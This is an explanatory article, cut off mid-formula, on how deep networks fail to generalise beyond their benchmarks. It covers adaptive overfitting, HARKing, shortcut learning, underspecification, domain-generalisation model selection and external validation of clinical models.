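# Failure of generalisation in deep learning, and how post hoc selection of hypotheses hides it

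## What generalisation and post hoc selection mean

A deep neural network is a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on a set of examples until the model's outputs mostly match the right answers. Generalisation is how well the model then does on data outside that set. Researchers usually measure it on a benchmark, a shared dataset and metric for comparing many models. The standard argument for a new method is that it beats the best earlier score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the "iron rule" of machine learning.

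A network can lead a benchmark and then fail in use. Models that read chest X-rays are a recent case. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, compared models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on data from elsewhere. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best models at one hospital turned out to be the worst for up to 75 per cent of the patients at another. For language models, Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports a looser sort of gap: top systems scored about 92 on medical exams but only 44.8 per cent on real clinical tasks. (There the task changed along with the data, so the two numbers are not quite comparable.)

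Such a failure can have two different causes. The benchmark score may have been too high even for the benchmark's own kind of data, because researchers tried many models and reported the one that happened to score best. Or the score may have been accurate, but the new data were different. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists overfitting to benchmarks and poor transfer to the real world as separate complaints, and they require different evidence. Post hoc selection means choosing what to report after seeing the results, whether that is a model, a dataset, a metric, a hypothesis or a random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run). It can inflate a score directly, but its connection to an accurate score that fails to carry over to new data is less direct.

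### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers split their data into three sets before they start. They use the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to choose between candidate models, and the test set only at the end. The candidates may differ in architecture or in hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Runestone Academy's *The Data Split* describes a procedure in which a team trains several candidates, keeps the one with the lowest validation error, and uses the test set for the final report.

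Some notation makes the reason clear. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution, meaning the source that produces pairs of an input $x$ and a correct label $y$. The population risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss over everything that source could produce:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is simply the model's true error rate. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has the whole distribution. What researchers can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over a finite set $S$ of $n$ examples:

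$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(f(x),y)$$

On the training set, this average is the training error. Training is designed to lower it, so a low training error is weak evidence of how the model will perform on other data. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) states that minimising the empirical risk does not guarantee good performance on unseen data.

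On an untouched test set, by contrast, the same average is an unbiased estimate of $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$, meaning that its expected value is exactly $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$. This holds if the model is final before anyone looks at the test examples and they are drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$, because each example then has an expected loss of $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$. The estimate from a particular test set can still be too high or too low, but these errors average to zero over possible test sets and tend to shrink as $n$ grows.

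A test score is a reliable estimate of a model's true error only if the model is independent of the test examples. LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* calls this independence a "warranty", which is lost if the test data played any part in training, including hyperparameter tuning. Suppose twenty models all have a true error rate of 20 per cent, make unrelated mistakes, and are scored on the same 1,000 examples. The lowest of the twenty measured error rates will, on average, be about 17.6 per cent. Choosing the model with that score does no harm, but publishing the score as its error rate would make the model look better than it is. A team therefore needs a test set as well as a validation set. The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. When researchers look at the test score, change the model and look again, they are using the test set as a validation set. The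 textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set, and the resulting inflation of scores is usually called adaptive overfitting.

The estimate from a perfectly clean test set is unbiased for $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$, the risk on the distribution that supplied the test examples, but it guarantees nothing about the risk on any other distribution. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* says that generalisation in the statistical sense concerns more data from the same source and "decidedly *not*" data from other sources. The first proposition in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) states formally that a model can minimise the population risk on one distribution, with nearly perfect performance there, and still fail on another. A model that minimises the population risk has in effect seen unlimited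 data from its own source, so a larger training set of the same kind would not fix the failure.

Generalisation fails in that proof because of a spurious correlation, in which a feature goes with the label in one distribution but not in the other. If nearly every boat in a photo collection sits on water, a network can do well by detecting water, a strategy called a shortcut. A test set from the same collection also shows nearly every boat on water, so the network does well on it too.

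### Where a drop in score comes from

When a model does worse on a new test set than on the old one, both problems are candidates. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gave the standard way of writing this down. They had built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Call the old test set $S$, from distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the new one $S'$, from distribution $\mathcal{D}'$. Their formula is in terms of error. In terms of accuracy, $A = 1 - L$, the signs flip and a drop comes out as a positive number:

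$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}} - A_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

As algebra this is trivial, because the middle quantities cancel. The interest is in what each bracket stands for.

The adaptivity gap is the difference between the model's score on the old test set and its true accuracy on the old distribution. If nobody had used the old test set to make decisions, the gap would be only random error. Years of tuning against the same examples can increase it, and training directly on the test set is the extreme case.

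The distribution gap is the difference between a model's true accuracies on two sources of data, so it is not due to chance. It can be large between two hospitals, but it can also arise between datasets that look interchangeable, because collecting and cleaning data involves many small decisions that no one fully records.

Sampling error arises from which examples happen to be drawn for the new test set. Recht and colleagues call it the "generalization gap". This is the established term, but it is confusing here because all three bracketed terms concern generalisation in the ordinary sense. Sampling error is the easiest of the three to bound. With 10,000 test images, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way.

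Of the accuracies in the equation, we can measure only those on the old and new test sets. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on the old test set and 80 on the new. Eight of the ten points might come from reuse of the old test set and two from a change in the data, or the other way round. We can't tell which, because $A_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $A_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are unknown. If the new images happen to be slightly easier, the gaps can even cancel, so that a real adaptivity gap produces no drop at all. Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models from about a decade of research. If tuning on the old test set caused the drop, later models, which were developed after more of this tuning, should gain less on the new data than on the old. The measurements did not show this pattern, which suggested that the distribution gap was responsible instead.

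### HARKing and its neighbours

Besides models, researchers also select hypotheses, a practice that the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr's definition requires a researcher both to form a hypothesis in light of the results and to present it in the research report as though it had come first.

Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, distinguishes constructing, retrieving and suppressing hypotheses. An invented case from machine learning illustrates all three. A team adds a component to an image classifier, hoping it will help with blurred photographs. It does not, but accuracy on small objects rises by a point. The team might now construct a new hypothesis, that the component preserves fine detail, and write the introduction around it. Kerr called this "pure HARKing". Or the team might search the literature,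 find an older paper that predicts a benefit for small objects, and cite it as the motivation for the experiment. Kerr called this kind of retrieval "empirically-inspired scholarship". The team might also leave out the idea about blur, which is "suppressing loser hypotheses".

In practice these go together. Rubin compares the combination to a sharpshooter who misses, rubs out the target and draws a new one around the bullet hole, so that every shot hits. Retrieval is a little different, because someone else proposed the hypothesis earlier without knowing the result, so it could still have turned out wrong. Researchers disagree about whether HARKing always does harm, and Kerr conceded that the balance of harms and benefits was an open question.

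It is common in the field where Kerr described it. Rubin collects six surveys, mostly of psychologists, in which between 27 and 58 per cent of respondents admitted to having done some form of it at least once. Those rates may not apply to machine learning, where Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, were still proposing a similar survey.

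Several other practices are easy to confuse with HARKing. P-hacking means varying the analysis until a result reaches statistical significance, and the hypothesis can stay the same throughout. Bell and Kampman regard searching over hyperparameters for a desired outcome as the deep learning counterpart of p-hacking. Publication bias means that positive results are more likely to be published. It can mislead readers even if every paper is honest. For example, twenty teams might test a useless idea, and only the one that gets a positive result by luck publishes.

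There is nothing wrong with openly exploratory research. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) applies a distinction from the life and social sciences to research on methods. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests hypotheses that the researcher stated beforehand, often on new data. HARKing presents exploratory research as confirmatory, sometimes unintentionally, because hindsight makes a surprising result feel expected. Salaudeen and colleagues' study is openly exploratory. They used an algorithm to look for groups of examples on which better benchmark accuracy went with worse accuracy in the new setting, and they report that they found these failures by searching for them.

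Writers on machine learning often use "HARKing" more loosely than Kerr did. Bell and Kampman apply it to testing various ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, and to the choice of metric or dataset. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) applies it to running extra statistical tests on finished experiments. In its example, a team finds no significant effect on a full dataset and then tests 20 subsets at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone should yield about one "significant" result. These practices are all post hoc selection, but under Kerr's definition they become HARKing only when somebody writes up the selected result as the original prediction.

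### The case that HARKing hides failures to generalise

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) brought the two subjects together. It is a discussion paper by self-described insiders and reports no experiments. The paper says that a network involves many design choices, that theory rarely predicts which will work, and that there are too many combinations to try them all. Researchers therefore fall back on what it calls "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual training algorithm. A student starts from a baseline or the best earlier model, changes something, measures the performance, and continues in whatever direction brought a small gain. The student stops at a publishable result and only then comes up with an explanation. Every step uses the same limited data, and often nobody runs a final test on untouched examples. Because a method that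 falls short of the best earlier score is hard to publish, Gencoglu and colleagues expect that most research in effect uses the test set as a validation set.

Explaining a result after seeing it can lead readers to expect more from a method, even though its score is the same. Suppose a model scores one point higher on a test set. That score alone gives little reason to expect a gain on other data, but if the team says the model is better because it preserves fine detail, readers may expect a gain wherever fine detail matters. Yet the team fitted that explanation to the only data on which it had seen the gain. Rubin describes a similar overfitting in hypotheses, which can fit the quirks of one sample along with whatever is real in it.

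The thesis makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that selection inflates scores. This inflation is the adaptivity gap, and testing on enough fresh examples from the same distribution would expose it. The second is that selection narrows the question to data on which the method works. Gencoglu and colleagues observe that the datasets in an experiment have to suit its hypothesis. Their example is Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers used extensively to test face recognition in unconstrained settings, although it contains only famous people. A high score on it may be accurate, and would then hold up on new photographs of celebrities. They also cite a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros, in which a simple classifier correctly identified which of twelve popular image datasets a picture came from 39 per cent of the time, against about 8 per cent for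 guessing. Datasets evidently have recognisable characteristics, and a method can suit one dataset and not another.

The paper tends to conflate the claims. It says the lower accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set demonstrates that researchers tune on test data, but a drop alone is consistent with either gap. It also argues that deep networks are very likely to overfit because they can represent almost any function. That would be overfitting to the training examples, which an untouched test set detects.

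The narrowing claim is harder to test, and it does not strictly require HARKing. A team could state its hypothesis in advance, run one test on held-out celebrity photographs and report the result faithfully, and still not know how well the system works on people who aren't celebrities.

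## Experiments on changed data: how networks fail outside their benchmarks

An ordinary test set contains the same shortcuts as the training data, so it cannot show that a network relies on them. Experimenters therefore change the data, for instance by putting an object on an unusual background, and see which networks still work.

### How training produces a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the team broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been sorting by position. Sorting by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since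 the moons were smaller, would have scored just as well on any test set with the original layout. They add that a convolutional network, a common design for images, could not have taken this shortcut, so the outcome depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

Photographs contain the same kind of trap. In the example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows usually stand on pasture and camels on sand. Suppose that a benchmark has equal numbers of each, and that the background matches the animal in 95 per cent of the pictures. One network looks only at the background. Another looks only at the animal's shape and is right 93 per cent of the time wherever the animal stands, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Their accuracies, in per cent, would be:

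| Network | Benchmark | Background unrelated to animal | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at background | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Looks at shape | 93 | 93 | 93 |

When either colour or an animal's shape is enough to classify the training pictures, a network trained from random parameters tends to rely on colour. Green or yellow across half a picture is easier to detect than an animal's outline, which changes with pose and distance and takes several layers working together to detect. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), citing several earlier studies, reports that networks tend to pick up the easier feature when it is enough to classify correctly.

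Once the network has learned the background, training pushes it less strongly towards shape. With the usual loss for two classes, each image's influence on the parameters is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong answer. At the start this is about 0.5 for every image. A network that has learned to trust the background to the right degree assigns 0.05 to the wrong answer on 95 per cent of the images and 0.95 on the other 5 per cent, which gives an average of

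$$0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95=0.095$$

If the two cues err independently, the push towards shape is now about a fifth of what it was.

It has not vanished, and with enough training the network may well learn to detect shape too. But the benchmark still gives it no credit for using shape. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 67 have a helpful background and a misleading shape, and about 47 have the reverse. When the cues disagree, the background is therefore the better bet, and a network with access to both gets its highest score by always following the background. (Real cues come in degrees, so a real network would mix them.)

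A researcher chooses between the two networks by testing both on untouched pictures from the same source. The background network scores two points higher, so the researcher picks it, even though it fails elsewhere. Both scores are accurate and the adaptivity gap is zero, so there is no overfitting in the statistical sense. Collecting more test pictures makes the wrong choice more likely. With 1,000 pictures, the lead is a little under two standard errors, so the shape network would occasionally score higher by luck. With 10,000, the lead is about six standard errors, and the wrong choice is practically certain.

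*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation close to this example. A shape feature determined the label, and a colour feature agreed with the label in up to 98 per cent of the training examples. The colours were reversed in the test data. At the strongest correlation, ordinary training gave a training accuracy of nearly 99 per cent and a test accuracy of 14 per cent, while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85 per cent on both. A model using colour alone would have scored 98 per cent in training and 2 per cent on the test, so the trained model evidently used shape a little. Full reversal is a harsher change than most real ones, and the simulation does not measure how often such changes occur.

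The same thing happens with real text. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, a 2026 study of fake news and sarcasm detection in three languages, classifiers relied on text length. The usual procedure of training on 80 per cent of a dataset and testing on the rest could not reveal this, since length predicted the label equally well in both parts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* recommends also testing on a different dataset, without further training, and running an experiment that holds length constant.

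### Datasets with a signature

A test on a different dataset is informative because datasets differ even when their makers aim at the same thing. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), which Gencoglu and colleagues cited, provides the classic evidence. A simple classifier trained on 1,000 images from each dataset correctly identified a picture's source dataset 39 per cent of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as Torralba and Efros added more images. Most people in their own laboratories scored more than 75 per cent on an informal version of the task.

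Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cut out from five datasets, because the datasets' different purposes could have explained the first result. Some contained street scenes and others single objects. The classifier still named the source dataset 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. The Caltech cars were mostly in side view, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

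They then measured how this affected recognition by training car classifiers on each of six datasets and testing each classifier on all six. Average precision, a metric that rewards ranking pictures with cars above pictures without, averaged 53.4 per cent on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5 per cent on the others. But a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets, averaging 33.9 per cent compared with 20.7 per cent on ImageNet, largely because two of the others were much easier. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects their difficulty as well as what the classifier has learned.

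These were small datasets and pre-deep-learning methods. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the naming game with modern networks on some of the largest and least curated image collections available. The networks picked the right dataset out of three with 84.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 33. Large datasets therefore still have signatures, and better networks are better at finding them. This does not by itself show that a network will fail, because a signature such as characteristic lighting becomes a shortcut only when it helps to predict the labels. But it is a good reason to distrust the phrase "in the wild" in the name of a dataset such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose celebrity portraits have a signature too.

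### Underspecification

In the cow example, the wrong network scores higher on the benchmark. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that often neither network scores higher. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently on other data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which of these models a team gets.

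Retraining a network with a new seed can help distinguish the two explanations. The defect should remain if the benchmark conflicts with the intended use, but change if the problem is underspecification. As an example of such a conflict, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. Any network that gets the best score on such pictures has to use the ink.

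One of their examples uses an epidemic model instead of a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average length of an infection. Early case counts reveal this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A $\beta$ of 0.5 per day with a $D$ of 4 days gives a growth rate of 0.25, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.35 with a $D$ of 10 days. In the standard model, the first pair leads to a peak with about 15 per cent of the population infected at once, and the second to about 36 per cent. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, so the one that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting guess.

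For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which had already learned from a much bigger image collection. They tested all of them on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on versions with severe digital corruption, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The mean accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies, were:

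| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

On pixelated pictures the ResNet copies varied more than twenty times as much as on ordinary ones. The ordinary scores also gave no clear indication of which copies would do well on the corrupted pictures. This supports the claim that the benchmark leaves important behaviour undetermined. It does not explain most of the failure, however. The copies lost 56 points on average when the pictures were pixelated, and a standard deviation of 2.4 is small beside that. Whatever causes the bulk of the drop is common to all the copies. (D'Amour and colleagues do call their method conservative, since changing the seed explores only some of the models that training could have produced.)

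Random seeds mattered more in language models. The team trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The team then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds. A team that trained one model and measured only its test score would not know where in that range the model fell.

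Underspecification also allows a team to select a model post hoc for a strength that may not generalise. Suppose a team tests 50 ResNets on pixelated pictures and reports the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best will score about 25 per cent, five points above the average. The test has 50,000 pictures, so sampling error is only about 0.2 points. Most of the advantage is therefore a real difference between seeds and would survive on new pixelated pictures. But D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between success on one kind of corruption and success on another, so the team would have little reason to expect the same seed to handle poor contrast. If the team called its model "robust", it would be generalising from the one condition it had used to select that model.

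### Domain generalisation and the choice of model

Researchers in the subfield of domain generalisation try to train networks that work on unfamiliar data. They train a network on data from several sources, called domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on a domain held out of training, such as sketches. They hope that whatever predicts the label in every training domain will also predict it in the new one.

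Model selection is difficult in domain generalisation because, by design, there is no validation set from the new domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some researchers chose their hyperparameters by rules that nobody had studied much, and that others did not describe how they chose them. Some could therefore have used the test data, and a reported gain might have come from more favourable tuning rather than from the new method.

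Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets, giving each method the same 20 random draws of hyperparameters and applying three selection rules to all of them. The first rule picks the model with the best validation accuracy on the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and picks the settings that do best on the domain left out. The third uses a validation set from the test domain itself, which they included for comparison but did not consider a valid way to benchmark. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

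No method beat plain training, which just minimises the average loss, by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. Plain training also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7 to 84.5 per cent on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The first result is stronger evidence because it compares the methods under equal conditions. For the second, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and a larger network than most earlier papers, and they say the competing methods might improve with the same changes.

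The effect of the selection rule is clearest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label to a degree that changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed for this situation, looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. When models were selected on the test domain, it reached 70.2 per cent accuracy, against 58.5 for plain training. When they were selected on the training domains, it reached 51.8, against 52.0. Selection and scoring used separate pictures, so the 70.2 is not a fluke of selection, but it depends on labelled examples from the domain that was supposed to be unseen. A paper that selected its own method on the test domain and the baseline on the training domains could report a gain of 18 points with every number accurate.

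*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also criticises these comparisons for starting from networks pretrained on large labelled image collections and for testing on one domain at a time. It recommends training from scratch, or pretraining without labels, and testing on several domains.

Selection can also go wrong when researchers try to remove a known shortcut. This requires examples in which the shortcut misleads, such as cows on sand, which are rare by definition. In the experiments of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two examples in each such group. The researchers chose between corrected models by their average accuracy over the groups, and the validation scores were much higher than the test scores. For the more complex shortcuts, validation sometimes selected the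 wrong hyperparameters. A model that guesses will get both examples right a quarter of the time, so among twenty such models with unrelated guesses, at least one will almost certainly do so. The inflated validation score then hides the model's failure to generalise.

### Does better benchmark accuracy mean better accuracy elsewhere?

The main evidence that benchmarks usually don't mislead researchers badly, despite the cow example, is *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on its training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. After a rescaling that stretches out the values near 0 and 100 per cent, the points fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation between 219 models for ImageNet and the rebuilt ImageNet test set, and 98.4 per cent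 for satellite images from later years. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

The line typically runs below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy on the new data. Their ranking mostly stays the same, however, so the model that wins on the benchmark is usually also the best on the shifted data. This holds only where the results lie close to the line. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line fitted much less closely for models trained from scratch, explaining 53.6 per cent of the variation. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95 per cent accuracy on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50 to 95 per cent on a new one.

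Some correlation between scores on different shifted test sets is expected, because better models tend to do better on everything, so a high correlation may show only that some models are better overall. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for this in language models by removing the part of each shifted score that the ordinary score predicts. It then measures whether success on one shifted test set still goes with success on another.

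Whether the points rise or fall depends partly on which models are in the plot. Go back to the cows, and let $a$ be the fraction of pictures on which a network follows the background, chosen at random, with shape deciding the rest. In per cent, its accuracies are

$$\text{benchmark} = 93 + 2a, \qquad \text{reversed} = 93 - 88a$$

Among networks that differ only in $a$, accuracy on the reversed pictures falls by 44 points for each point gained on the benchmark. But both accuracies can rise together when networks rely on the background equally and differ in overall skill. A plot with many networks of this second kind and few of the first will show a rising line even though the trade-off exists.

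Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that this is why earlier studies missed the trade-off. ("ID" and "OOD" stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) Using Camelyon17, they took ten networks that others had trained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. They also used a method that pushes 24 copies of that layer to rely on different features. Within a single starting network, higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals often went with lower accuracy on the new one. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, the pattern disappeared.

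The study found inverse correlations to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, this time with standard training methods. On two of these, stopping training at the best ordinary validation score meant missing the best accuracy on the shifted data. This is direct evidence that choosing by benchmark score can pick the wrong model on data that researchers use. How much this matters in practice is less clear. On Camelyon17, the ordinarily trained models differed very little on the familiar hospitals, the pattern was not equally visible for every starting network, and in some cases it was visible only in enlarged plots. The study does not establish that inverse correlations are common.

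A second objection, made by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, is that many shifted test sets leave the spurious correlation intact. If the new pictures come from another farm that also has cows on grass, the background network will still score 95 per cent, and the test will not reveal its reliance on grass. They derived the conditions under which a shift does expose such reliance, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when these hold. They then audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still show the line, which suggests that they are unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. On this view, Miller and colleagues' measurements remain valid but cannot show that shortcuts are harmless. The audit does not show that shortcuts usually do harm either, because that depends on whether the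 changes a system meets in use tend to preserve the correlation, as a second farm would, or break it, as a desert would.

Averaging can hide the problem even when a test set contains it. If each extra point on the benchmark brings a gain of 1.4 points on half of the shifted pictures and a loss of 0.2 on the other half, the whole set shows a gain of 0.6. In their study of aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues found groups within widely used shifted test sets on which accuracy fell as benchmark accuracy rose, and these groups sometimes made up more than half of the set. Because they had searched for these groups, the pattern should be checked on models that played no part in the search. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) finds that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the relationship negative, and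 that larger datasets do not fix this.

### Recent models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers that are small by current standards. Researchers have since looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about pictures or text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected cases from existing multiple-choice benchmarks for models that process both pictures and text. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find candidates, had two people annotate them, and used altered examples to check that the suspected feature caused the failure. They acknowledge that starting from one model may have limited the search to spurious correlations close to that model's training data. Because of how the cases were selected, the collection can show that such failures occur in large models, but not how often they occur overall.

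*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes work by de Leeuw and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols and fell back on the symbols' learned associations. The paper also notes that fine-tuning on artificial causal problems raises accuracy dramatically, but that the gain could come from either better reasoning or a new shortcut in those problems. A higher score on more problems of the same kind can't distinguish the two, just as testing on more stars and moons in the usual corners would not have helped Geirhos and colleagues.

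Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this sort of ambiguity in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it a little further on a small dataset that gave the gravitational force on a planet at each point. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. If the network had organised its predictions around this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force, but its force predictions were poor. When the team searched for a formula that matched these predictions, the formula they found did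 not resemble Newton's law, and different slices of the data gave different formulas.

The general form of the test, which they call an inductive bias probe, looks at how a model fills in the gaps after seeing very little data. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state behind an input $x$. In the board game Othello, for instance, $x$ is a sequence of moves and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board. The researchers generate many small datasets $D$ by giving each state a random label of 0 or 1, fit the model to each, and call its predictions $\hat m_D$. Two probabilities then matter, for randomly chosen inputs $x$ and $x'$:

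$$P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

The first score is high if the model treats two move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and the second is high if it treats different boards differently. A model needs to do well on both, because one that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score on the first. The Othello models tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which is enough to predict a legal move but doesn't distinguish boards that differ in other ways. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better results on the probe did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on the true state.

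The simulation behind the planetary result left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, which Kepler's geometric rules describe as well as Newton's law does. Training the network to predict accurately therefore did little to favour one over the other. This makes the orbit task a case of underspecification more than a failure to learn what the data contained, and it limits what the experiment can show about models trained on richer data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces had failed to emerge even when a transformer the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, was trained on 20 billion tokens (the units of data such a model reads). More orbits of the same kind had evidently not been enough, and the paper instead uses inductive biases, the assumptions built into a model and its training, to explain which account of the motion a transformer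 learns.

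## Deployed systems and tests at new sites

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed the data on purpose. Using a model at a new hospital is a similar test, because hospitals already differ in their scanners, patients and working habits. Hospitals also record what later happened to their patients, information that photograph benchmarks lack.

### What a test at a new site measures

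External validation means testing a finished model on data from another institution or period. Internal validation uses held-out data from the same source as the training data. The difference between the two scores includes the distribution gap, which a split of one hospital's data cannot reveal. But external validation usually relies on stored data, so the model's output affects nobody's care, and the researchers can leave out patients whose images are poor.

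In a prospective trial, researchers decide which patients are eligible and what to measure, then run the system in the clinic and record the results. Those results reflect the effects of blurred photographs, slow internet connections and doctors who ignore the system or trust it too much. If the researchers also randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the system is the likely cause of any clear difference in outcome.

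Doctors who use an accurate model do not automatically become as accurate as the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent.

Many of the studies below report the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

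### The same hospitals on both sides of the split

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two sites and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

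The internal score was high largely because the hospitals had very different patients. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If $p$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $q$ is the same share among the other images, then, counting ties as half,

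$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$$

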